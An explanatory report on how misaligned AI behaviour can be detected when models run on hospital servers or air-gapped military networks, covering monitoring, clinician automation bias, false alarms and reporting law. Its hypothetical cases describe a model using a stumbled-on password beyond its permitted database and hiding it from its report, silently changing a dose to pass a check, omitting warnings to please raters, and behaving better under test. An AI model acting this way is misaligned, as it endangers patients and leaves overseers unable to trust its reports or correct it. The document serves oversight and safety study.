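# Detecting misaligned AI behaviour in deployments the developer cannot observe

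## What a developer can and cannot see once a model runs elsewhere

Detecting misaligned behaviour in unobserved deployments means finding out that an AI model has acted against the intentions of its developer and its legitimate users when it runs on computers the developer cannot observe. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the deployer is the organisation that runs or uses it. When people use a chatbot on its developer's website, the developer can read at least some of what goes in and comes out. But a hospital may run a model on its own servers to keep patient records in the building, and a military command may run one on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. In both settings the developer usually sees neither the questions nor the answers, and learns of misbehaviour only if somebody on site notices it and tells the developer.

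Drug companies face a similar problem. They don't watch patients take their pills, so they rely on doctors and patients to suspect rare side effects and report them. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well such reporting works for drugs, vaccines, medical devices and aircraft, but how much of what they learned applies to AI models is an open question. A big advantage with models is that investigators can run them again on the same input, but unlike a pill, a model may behave better when it appears to be under test.

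### Misaligned behaviour, error, misuse and tampering

Suppose a hospital has a model draft its discharge letters, with instructions to warn of dangerous drug combinations, and one letter goes out without a warning it needed. The model may have failed to recognise the interaction, which is an error. A clerk may have told it to leave warnings out so that letters would be signed off faster, which is misuse. Someone with access to the server may have altered the model so that it never criticises one manufacturer's drug, which is tampering. Or the model may have recognised the interaction and left the warning out anyway, because shorter letters had earned better ratings during its training. This last case is misaligned behaviour, because nobody told the model to omit the warning and neither the developer nor the hospital wanted it to.

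The same distinctions apply to a model that helps a military command sort images and route supplies. It is an error if the model mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, misuse if an analyst uses the model to track a former partner, and tampering if a foreign intelligence service slips in an altered copy that overlooks one class of ship. It is misaligned behaviour if the model is told to work inside one database but uses a password it came across to get into another, finishes the job sooner, and leaves its use of the password out of its report.

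These examples are invented, but incidents similar to the database case have happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing, when the developers were in a position to find out, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

Some real cases fit none of the four labels well. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), attributed the refusals to the CDC not having the version that Anthropic tailors for government. The refusals frustrated a legitimate user, but a model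 with safeguards meant for the general public was doing roughly what its developer intended. The problem seems to have been the wrong product for the job rather than misalignment. Anthropic heard about it and worked with partner companies and the government to fix it. Developers can hear about refusals easily because users notice them at once, unlike a missing drug warning.

### Weights, prompts, logs and classifiers

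A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Training sets the weights, and running the model means using them in a long series of calculations on input text, called the prompt. Anyone with the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer, and the calculations send no information back to the developer. Many models can also use tools, such as a web search or a database query, and so work as agents that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

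Software around the model can log each prompt, output and tool call, along with the time and the model version. Whoever runs the servers decides whether to keep a log, for how long, and who can read it. A monitoring classifier is a second program, often a smaller model, that reads the traffic and scores it, for instance for how likely a request is to concern a weapon. Depending on how engineers set it up, the classifier stores the score, alerts a person or blocks the exchange. A stored score has no effect until someone looks at it, so it helps the developer only if the developer has access to it.

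An investigator needs access to several of these parts to tell apart the four causes of a missing drug warning. The log should reveal misuse, because the clerk's instruction is in the prompt. A checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, reveals whether someone has swapped or altered the weights. Misaligned behaviour is harder to distinguish from error. An investigator would want to run the same model again on the recorded input, then vary the details and read any reasoning the model wrote down. If the warnings disappear only when the letter is long, or only when nobody seems to be checking, random error becomes a poor explanation.

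Replaying an input once without seeing a problem tells an investigator little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for NIST, the US standards agency, stresses this variability. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The survey also describes an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A hospital with perfect logs may be in the same position as that team, because the developer holds much of the information needed to explain what the logs record.

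### Five degrees of visibility

How much the developer sees depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows. The arrangements below are ordered from most to least visibility. Contracts vary, so the entries describe the usual division of control.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the logs | Who can update the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer |
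| A partner's cloud | The cloud company or the customer; the developer's share depends on the contract | The developer supplies new versions and the cloud company installs them | The cloud company or the customer; the developer mainly through its contract |
| A customer network where the developer runs the safeguards | Usually the customer, though the developer's classifiers read the traffic | The developer, with the customer's cooperation | The customer; the developer to the extent that its safeguards can block |
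| A customer network where the logs stay with the customer | The customer | The customer or its contractor, by installing a replacement | The customer |
| Any computer, from downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep logs | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

A developer does not see everything even on its own service, since it may have promised business customers not to read or share their data. When a cloud company is between the developer and the customer, each party sees only part of what happens. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research on this point: "developers, hosts and providers have only partial information".

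Developers can see least when they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google released one, Gemma 4, under a free licence in spring 2026. A hospital can download it without a contract with Google, which has no reliable list of where copies are running and cannot recall them. The hospital's engineers can also train their copy further. Its behaviour then depends partly on their training, and its checksum no longer matches the original's, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

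An internet connection does not determine how much a developer can see of a deployment. A hospital server may be online all day without sending the developer any data, while the developer's own employees may work inside a classified network that has no outside connection.

Hospitals can fall anywhere on the scale, and privacy limits what the developer can see as much as technology does. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that the deployer cannot legally share without consent. Removing names may not solve this, because the times and details in an incident report can be enough to identify someone. A hospital that catches a model misbehaving may therefore be unable to give the developer the exchange that proves it. Deployers cannot see all AI use either. A hospital cannot log a conversation on a nurse's phone, for example, and workshop participants complained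 that they did not know which AI systems their staff used, especially on personal devices and accounts.

When a model runs elsewhere, its developer does not know how people are using it unless the deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds. Rao and colleagues report that one workshop participant asked how to monitor in an air-gapped environment at all, but they record no answer.

### Claude Gov

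The best-documented deployment that a developer cannot observe is military, and the details are public because of a lawsuit. Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national-security customers, through partner companies' platforms. In early 2026, the department alleged that Anthropic could disable or alter the models during operations, which brought the question of who could see and change what before a judge.

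The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot view prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. Claude Gov has a limited monitoring safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. No one can patch the model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which then completely replaces the old one.

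Anthropic likewise wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed that April in a parallel case, that once Claude is running in classified environments, the company has "no visibility into how it is used" and cannot operate or access classifiers or any other monitoring of the model. It can influence the model's behaviour only beforehand. The Intercept reports, for example, that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, he did not know.

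Anthropic had a strong reason to stress how little access it had, because it was accused of having too much. But the department's side, which runs the networks, had an equally strong reason to produce evidence of a back door and produced none. The court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. That makes it about as well established as a fact about a classified system is likely to be in public, whatever the outcome of the wider dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that a federal appeals court ruled against Anthropic in September 2026 and that the company has sought a rehearing.

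The risk scores deserve more attention than they got in court, because somebody on the customer's side could have a record of which prompts looked dangerous. But the scores rate prompts, which reflect what the person wanted. An innocent request that the model carries out in a way nobody intended would presumably score low, so the system's only monitor is better placed to catch misuse than misaligned behaviour.

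This arrangement is also ending. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September 2026 that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, the military's main data and targeting platform, now have models from OpenAI and xAI. The public knows less about what those developers can see than about what Anthropic can see.

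### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI says it kept much more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, never on devices in the field, with protections that OpenAI operates and over which it keeps "full discretion". OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers. Its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's staff, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". If all this works as described, the deployment belongs in the middle row of the table and shows that a developer can see something of how its model behaves on a classified network.

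That description may not be fully reliable, because it is OpenAI's account of its own contract, written to defend a deal that had drawn heavy criticism. The Intercept has since obtained an amended contract, dated 27 February 2026, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. It supports one part of the account, that OpenAI engineers can go as far forward as combatant commands. But the government blacked out all the text under the heading "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot read the section that would show what OpenAI can see. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he is hardly a neutral judge, as a rival who had just lost the business.

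Even if the whole contract were public, it would still be unclear whether the setup could detect misaligned behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI says the setup lets it check that the customer does not cross three red lines: domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. All three concern what people do with the model. A classifier that looks for surveillance requests may not flag an agent that conceals a step from its operator. The security-cleared alignment researchers seem more useful here, because they specialise in recognising such behaviour. Their usefulness would depend on how many there are, what they may read, and how much they may tell colleagues without a clearance. OpenAI gives no detail on any of these.

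The evidence on Google comes only from press reports. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that the company agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, and that the government can ask it to adjust the safety settings and content filters. The article adds that Google cannot see the queries, outputs or resulting decisions on air-gapped networks. More than 580 Google employees had made a similar objection in a letter the day before the announcement. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* also contrasts Google's terms with OpenAI's "full discretion", but it relies on a single report in The Information, so the two articles provide little independent confirmation.

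The contract papers The Intercept has received for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. But the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, where such a section would be. On present evidence, Google's deployment looks closer to Claude Gov than to OpenAI's, though further documents could change that.

### What becomes of the safety argument

Before releasing a model, a developer needs an argument that it is safe enough. Engineers call this argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. It often relies partly on monitoring, on the grounds that if the model misbehaved, someone would catch it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Training makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards detect harmful activity in real time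 and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy sets out what customers may not do.

When the model runs on a network Anthropic cannot see, it keeps its training, but the safeguards are reduced to a list of scores that Anthropic cannot open. The usage policy still exists as a promise, but Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it, and it binds people, so it does nothing about a model that departs from its instructions unprompted. The claim that someone would catch misaligned behaviour therefore has to mean someone at the deployer, and the rest of the argument depends on training and on tests before deployment.

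The department and the cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before anyone may use it operationally. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, so the testers are at least independent of the developer. A deployed copy stays fixed, so last month's test was of the same model, but the work people give it changes. Rao and colleagues warn that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that some models have detected when they are being evaluated. The second problem is more troubling because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass every evaluation. Its misbehaviour could then be caught only during real use, which the developer cannot observe.

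A developer that monitors the same model, or a close relative, in millions of ordinary conversations may see a problem there before it appears in a deployment the developer cannot observe. A hospital that runs an unmodified commercial model probably benefits from this monitoring. The monitoring reveals less about Claude Gov, which has its own training and guardrails and handles classified material that the commercial version may refuse to process. It reveals even less about an open-weight model that a hospital has retrained on its own records.

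### From occurrence to correction

Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. A developer would expect to hear this if the model had never misbehaved, but also if it had misbehaved and nobody noticed, or if somebody noticed and told only a supervisor. How reassuring the absence of complaints is depends on how likely a complaint was to reach the developer.

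Detecting and correcting misaligned behaviour in a deployment the developer cannot observe takes several steps. Someone on site must notice the behaviour and recognise it as more than an oddity. That person must report it to somebody who can act, though in a classified unit the report may never reach the developer. Someone must then combine the report with those from other sites so that a pattern can show. Investigators must confirm that the model was the cause, rather than a user, an intruder or a fault in the surrounding software. Finally, someone must correct every copy still running, including offline copies that the developer cannot reach.

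Some cases are lost because staff miss them and others because staff don't report them, and these losses multiply. Suppose, using made-up rates, that a model suppresses a drug warning in one discharge letter out of 100,000, and a hospital has it write 2,000 letters a day, so there is one case every 50 days. If staff catch one case in five and report one in ten of those they catch, the hospital files a report about once every seven years, too rarely for anyone there to see a pattern. A hundred such hospitals that pooled their reports would get around fifteen a year, enough to make somebody investigate. But if staff caught only one case in fifty, the hundred hospitals together would get one or two reports a year.

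## How misbehaviour is noticed, or missed, on site

The catch rates in that example, one in five and one in fifty, were made up. The real rate depends heavily on what the model did, because some misbehaviour interrupts people's work and some leaves everything looking normal.

### Visible acts, plausible outputs and concealed behaviour

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to tidy its shared drive, and the agent deletes a folder of referral letters that a clerk had told it to leave alone. Somebody will soon look for the letters and complain. The clerk can see that the result contradicts the instruction without knowing anything about AI. Establishing that the model was responsible may take longer, since a colleague or a failing disk could also have lost the files. Even strange text from a model can have a mundane cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*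 (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how faulty graphics chips can make a model produce gibberish.

A wrong output that looks plausible is much easier to miss. A discharge letter that omits a drug warning reads like a letter for a patient who needed no warning, so the doctor signing it has to think of the warning unprompted. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, singles out omissions as hard to spot for this reason. Checking drafts is still worthwhile. The review cites a study in which human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

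Omissions are also common. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models and specialised clinical tools on cases drawn from real requests for a specialist's advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases, and the worst in 24.6%. If a model deliberately left out a warning and a doctor did notice it was missing, the doctor would therefore have good reason to think it was an ordinary mistake.

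Concealed behaviour is even harder to notice. When the military model uses a password it came across and leaves that step out of its report, the analyst gets a correct answer sooner than expected, and nothing prompts them to check how the model got it. If harm follows, it may appear months later in another unit, where nobody connects it with the model. An analyst who is suspicious and repeats the request may also see nothing wrong, if the model behaves better when a request looks like a test. Rao and colleagues list identifying deceptive behaviour as an unsolved problem in monitoring.

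A reporting system that relies on visible harm will catch these cases in the same order. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions of an AI incident require harm to have occurred, and that no widely adopted system collects near misses. Under such a definition, the deleted folder counts as an incident at once. The missing warning counts only if the patient is harmed and somebody traces the harm to the letter. The borrowed password may never count, although the developer would learn more about misalignment from it than from the other two, since a model seldom hides a step by accident.

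### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

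The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given errors also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was presumably larger, because half of this group's recommendations were sound and some physicians never looked at them.

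A lower score doesn't show how many people noticed the errors. An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closer to measuring this, with a task that resembles drafting discharge letters. According to PCMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, Epocrates reports, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. The catch rate was therefore roughly between a quarter and a third, not far above the invented figure of one in five. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

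The study was small and simulated, but many hospitals now use AI for this kind of work. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 42% of US hospitals used AI to draft messages to patients in 2025 and 34% used it for discharge summaries.

People seem much more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer when it looks well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then saw an AI tool's answer with its citations. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 64.6% of these 48 decisions. They did so in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that a citation supported the tool's answer, compared with 23 of the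 25 where they saw no such support.

These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have concerned harder questions. The pattern is still worrying, because a model that deliberately misled a doctor could presumably also pick a citation that looked right. Chanda and colleagues also found that the tool raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors have good reason to trust a tool like that, and they miss its rare errors because they trust it.

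Experience helps people notice an AI system's errors, but experienced people still miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%.

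Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an image model in which pathologists made their diagnosis worse by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is low largely because the model was wrong only 120 times. The pathologists followed it into error in about a tenth of those cases, which is still far better than the radiologists did.

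*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot in real clinics. A statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. Nobody planted errors, though, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

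Doctors also reject good advice. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that AI help improved performance, but physicians often left out valuable recommendations the AI had made. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) likewise found that physicians both trusted incorrect outputs and distrusted correct ones. Some complaints to a reporting system will therefore be about correct outputs.

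The experiments with planted errors probably overstate how carefully people check drafts in practice. Errors appeared in 4 of 18 drafts, or 3 of 6 cases, and a person who has just found one mistake will look harder for the next. A doctor who signs discharge letters all year and has never seen a suppressed warning doesn't have that reason to look harder.

All of these studies tested clinicians, so their figures may not apply to military or intelligence users. A doctor can examine the patient, but an analyst may have no independent view of the place in a satellite image and may never learn whether the model's summary was right. This suggests that analysts would catch a smaller share of the model's errors. Training in cross-checking sources could raise that share, and the clinical results cannot show which effect is larger.

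### What hospitals test for themselves

A hospital can test its models on its own patients' data instead of waiting for a doctor to notice a problem, and many hospitals say they do. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey that asked US hospitals about predictive AI, meaning models that sort patients or give them a risk score, such as the chance of readmission.

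| Among hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored after deployment | 79% | 58% |

In 2023, 63% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% did so for bias, and both shares later rose. But the hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey and found that about a third of the hospitals with predictive models did none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their models.

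The figures are weak evidence about language models, which hospitals adopted very quickly. Richwine and colleagues estimate that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share the year before. Experience with predictive models doesn't transfer easily either. Hospitals can check a readmission score against whether the patient comes back, but they have no comparable outcome for checking a discharge letter drafted by a language model.

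Tests of average accuracy would also miss rare misbehaviour. If a model suppresses a warning in one letter out of 100,000, a hospital that carefully checks 1,000 letters has about a 1% chance of seeing a bad one. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of expert review by sampling, because reviewers can judge the cases they examine but cannot systematically find rare, severe failures. Finding those failures requires checking every output, which only software can do.

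### What a local monitor can do

Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers layer their monitoring. Fast filters and classifiers screen prompts and outputs in real time, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically search the stored logs for problems the earlier checks missed. None of this requires an internet connection, so a deployer with enough computing power could run it on an air-gapped network.

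An action log offers the best chance of catching a concealed act. Software outside the model can record each file the model opens and each password it uses. A program can then compare the model's own report with the log and flag any step the report leaves out. This works only if the log covers every tool the model uses and the model cannot alter it. A log is less useful when the misbehaviour consists of words. If the model leaves a warning out of a letter, for example, a record of the letter won't show why the warning is missing.

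A simple rule may catch missing warnings better than a classifier. The hospital can run each patient's prescriptions through a database of drug interactions and flag the chart for review whenever the letter omits a warning that the database gives. Hospitals already use such rules to choose which charts to review for unreported harm. The rule checks every letter the same way, however confidently it is written, but it finds only the omissions that somebody thought of in advance. A classifier can look for a wider range of problems if it covers the model's outputs as well as the prompts, whereas Claude Gov's risk scores cover only the prompts.

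Somebody also has to read the alerts. A pharmacist could judge a flagged letter in a minute but would understand little of a list of database calls, and the reverse is true of most IT staff. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made several bodies accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a dedicated committee, while 41% included IT staff. A committee that meets once a month is poorly placed to handle daily alerts. On a classified network, the reader also needs a security clearance, which rules out most specialists in misaligned behaviour.

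Automated monitors miss many incidents even at a company with strong reasons to build good ones. Chen and colleagues studied Microsoft's records of incidents in its generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Many of the AI monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed.

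Most of these incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments. Only 14.5% of the serious incidents that the researchers examined in depth involved invalid output, and users were often the ones who reported such problems. The 38.3% is also a share of detected incidents only, leaving out any that both people and monitors missed, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate what share of misbehaviour its staff would catch. It does suggest that a deployer who relies on software alone would lose a large source of reports.

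### Why false alarms swamp rare events

At Microsoft, 11.0% of the AI incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. Chen and colleagues consider the AI rate high, but about nine in ten of those alarms were still real. Monitors can achieve this because service failures are fairly common and easy to measure. One Microsoft monitor, for example, raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour.

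Rare misbehaviour is a different matter. Suppose one output in 100,000 is bad and a monitor catches 90% of bad outputs, which is its sensitivity. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of good outputs. These would be excellent figures for a program that has to judge free text. Over ten million outputs, the monitor would produce roughly these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
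| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Staff would face about 111 false alarms for each true one. In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are bad, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms per true alarm is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*). When *p* is tiny, improving the sensitivity hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every bad output would raise 100 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps much more, and a rate of one in 100,000 would bring the ratio down to about one to one.

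For the hospital that writes 2,000 letters a day, the original monitor would raise two false alarms a day and a true one about every eight weeks. Reviewing these alerts would take little time, but the pharmacist who reads them will have dismissed around a hundred in a row before the true one, and may well dismiss that one too. For agents, the number of alerts becomes a problem. If a military command logged a million agent actions a day, the same false-alarm rate would produce a thousand alerts daily.

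Layered monitoring can improve these odds considerably. If a second, slower check threw out 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, staff would see about 100 false alarms and 81 true ones per ten million outputs. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may both miss the same well-disguised output, and such outputs are most likely to come from a model that conceals its behaviour.

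Even a correct alert may go no further than the person who reads it. A hospital pharmacist may see that a warning is missing from an AI-drafted letter, add it and send the letter. The patient is safe, but unless the hospital asks staff to record such corrections, the edited letter may be its only trace of the misbehaviour. Members of the public can post a chatbot's strange answer online and find out whether others have seen the same thing, but patient privacy or secrecy usually prevents staff in these deployments from doing so.

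## Who must report to whom in civilian use

A nurse or pharmacist who corrects a model's draft and tells nobody usually breaks no law. Several laws require somebody to report faulty software or AI, but most are written for products that have a manufacturer and have already hurt someone. When a hospital runs its own copy of a model, the model may have no manufacturer and may not have hurt anyone yet.

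Suppose a hospital has downloaded an open-weight model, trained it further on its own records and set it to write medication summaries for patients going home. The hospital tells the model to copy every dose exactly and to flag any entry that fails an automatic format check. One patient's record says to take a blood thinner twice a day, in wording that fails the check. The model writes "once a day" instead, which passes, and flags nothing. A nurse compares the summary with the chart and corrects the dose before the patient leaves.

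This is a near miss because the wrong dose could have caused a stroke but did not. If the log shows that the model read the right dose before changing it, the case looks more like misaligned behaviour than error, and the developer would have good reason to want the details.

### Reporting a faulty device in the United States

Software can count as a medical device, so in the US the case may fall under device law. The table lists the main duties in *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a guide from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. Each time limit, except the one for the annual summary, runs from the day the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of the event.

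| Who reports | What | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | A death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
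| Hospital | A summary of the year's deaths and serious injuries | FDA | 1 January |
| Hospital | A malfunction that seriously injured nobody | No duty to report | None |

If the nurse had missed the change and the patient had died of a stroke, the hospital would have had ten working days to report the death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) covers deaths that a device "has or may have caused or contributed to", so the hospital would have had to report even without proof that the software was to blame.

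The hospital doesn't have to report the error to anyone because the nurse caught it. The law would require the manufacturer to report such a malfunction if a repeat was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, but the manufacturer is unlikely to witness a near miss and can't report one it hasn't heard about.

Any written, electronic or oral message alleging that a medical device is unsafe or performs badly counts as a complaint, and the manufacturer must evaluate it to decide whether the event is reportable. If the hospital had bought its summary tool from a device company, a phone call from the nurse would oblige the company to look into the problem. The FDA might still receive little detail, because it has let eligible manufacturers send malfunction reports as quarterly summaries since 2018.

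The hospital can also report directly to the FDA through MedWatch, the agency's voluntary reporting programme. For years, device reports went into a public database called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for all the products it regulates, and said it would replace MAUDE in May. The older systems had handled about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the new platform does not change reporting duties. But it should make the reports easier to use, because it updates in near real time and goes back to 1986, while MAUDE covered only the last ten years.

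A model developer could search such a database without any hospital's permission. But the reporting form identifies a device by details such as its brand and serial number, so the name of the language model inside may appear only if somebody writes it in the description. The data are also incomplete. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that researchers found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

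### When there is no device, or no manufacturer

The hospital in the example did not buy its tool from a device company, and the tool may not legally be a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including administrative software and some programs that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Whether a tool that summarises a medication list meets the definition could depend on what it does and what the hospital intends it for. If it doesn't meet the definition, the device rules don't require a report even when a patient dies.

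If the tool is a device, it is hard to say who manufactured it. The model's developer is probably not a device manufacturer, because it released a general-purpose model and the FDA decides what counts as a device mainly by its intended use. The hospital is arguably the manufacturer, since it chose the medical purpose, retrained the model and built the software around it. It would then have 30 days to report a malfunction of the tool to the FDA, but few hospitals are likely to see themselves as manufacturers. The rule that sends reports to the FDA when the manufacturer is unknown doesn't help much either, because it covers only serious injuries.

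A US hospital can also report to a patient safety organisation, which collects and analyses reports from many hospitals in confidence. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, material that a hospital prepares for such an organisation is privileged, so people suing the hospital generally cannot obtain it. Reporting is voluntary and can include near misses, whether or not the software is a device. Of the existing health routes, this one probably suits the nurse's case best.

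The confidentiality that encourages hospitals to report also makes their reports harder to share. The Act lets a hospital disclose privileged material about a product to the FDA and to companies that must report to the FDA, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't one of those companies. The organisation could send the developer a version of the report without identifying details, or the hospital could give the developer the same facts from its ordinary records, but neither has to.

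European device law is stricter about near misses but has a similar gap for hospitals. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents include events that *might* have led to serious harm, so a manufacturer that heard about the wrong dose would probably have to report it. For hospitals, the Regulation only requires member states to encourage staff to report, though some countries go further in national law.

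Most of the Regulation's requirements also do not apply to devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, if the hospital meets certain conditions, such as reviewing its experience with the device and correcting any faults. A European hospital that built its own summary tool could therefore satisfy the law by fixing the problem on its own server, without telling other hospitals that had downloaded the same model.

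### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act, which excludes purely military systems, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

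According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits are:

- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law
- 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report
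- 15 days for other serious incidents

These limits run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, where applicable, from when the deployer does. If necessary, the provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This last rule suits AI well, because a hospital that replaced a misbehaving model and deleted the old weights would destroy what investigators need to replay the incident.

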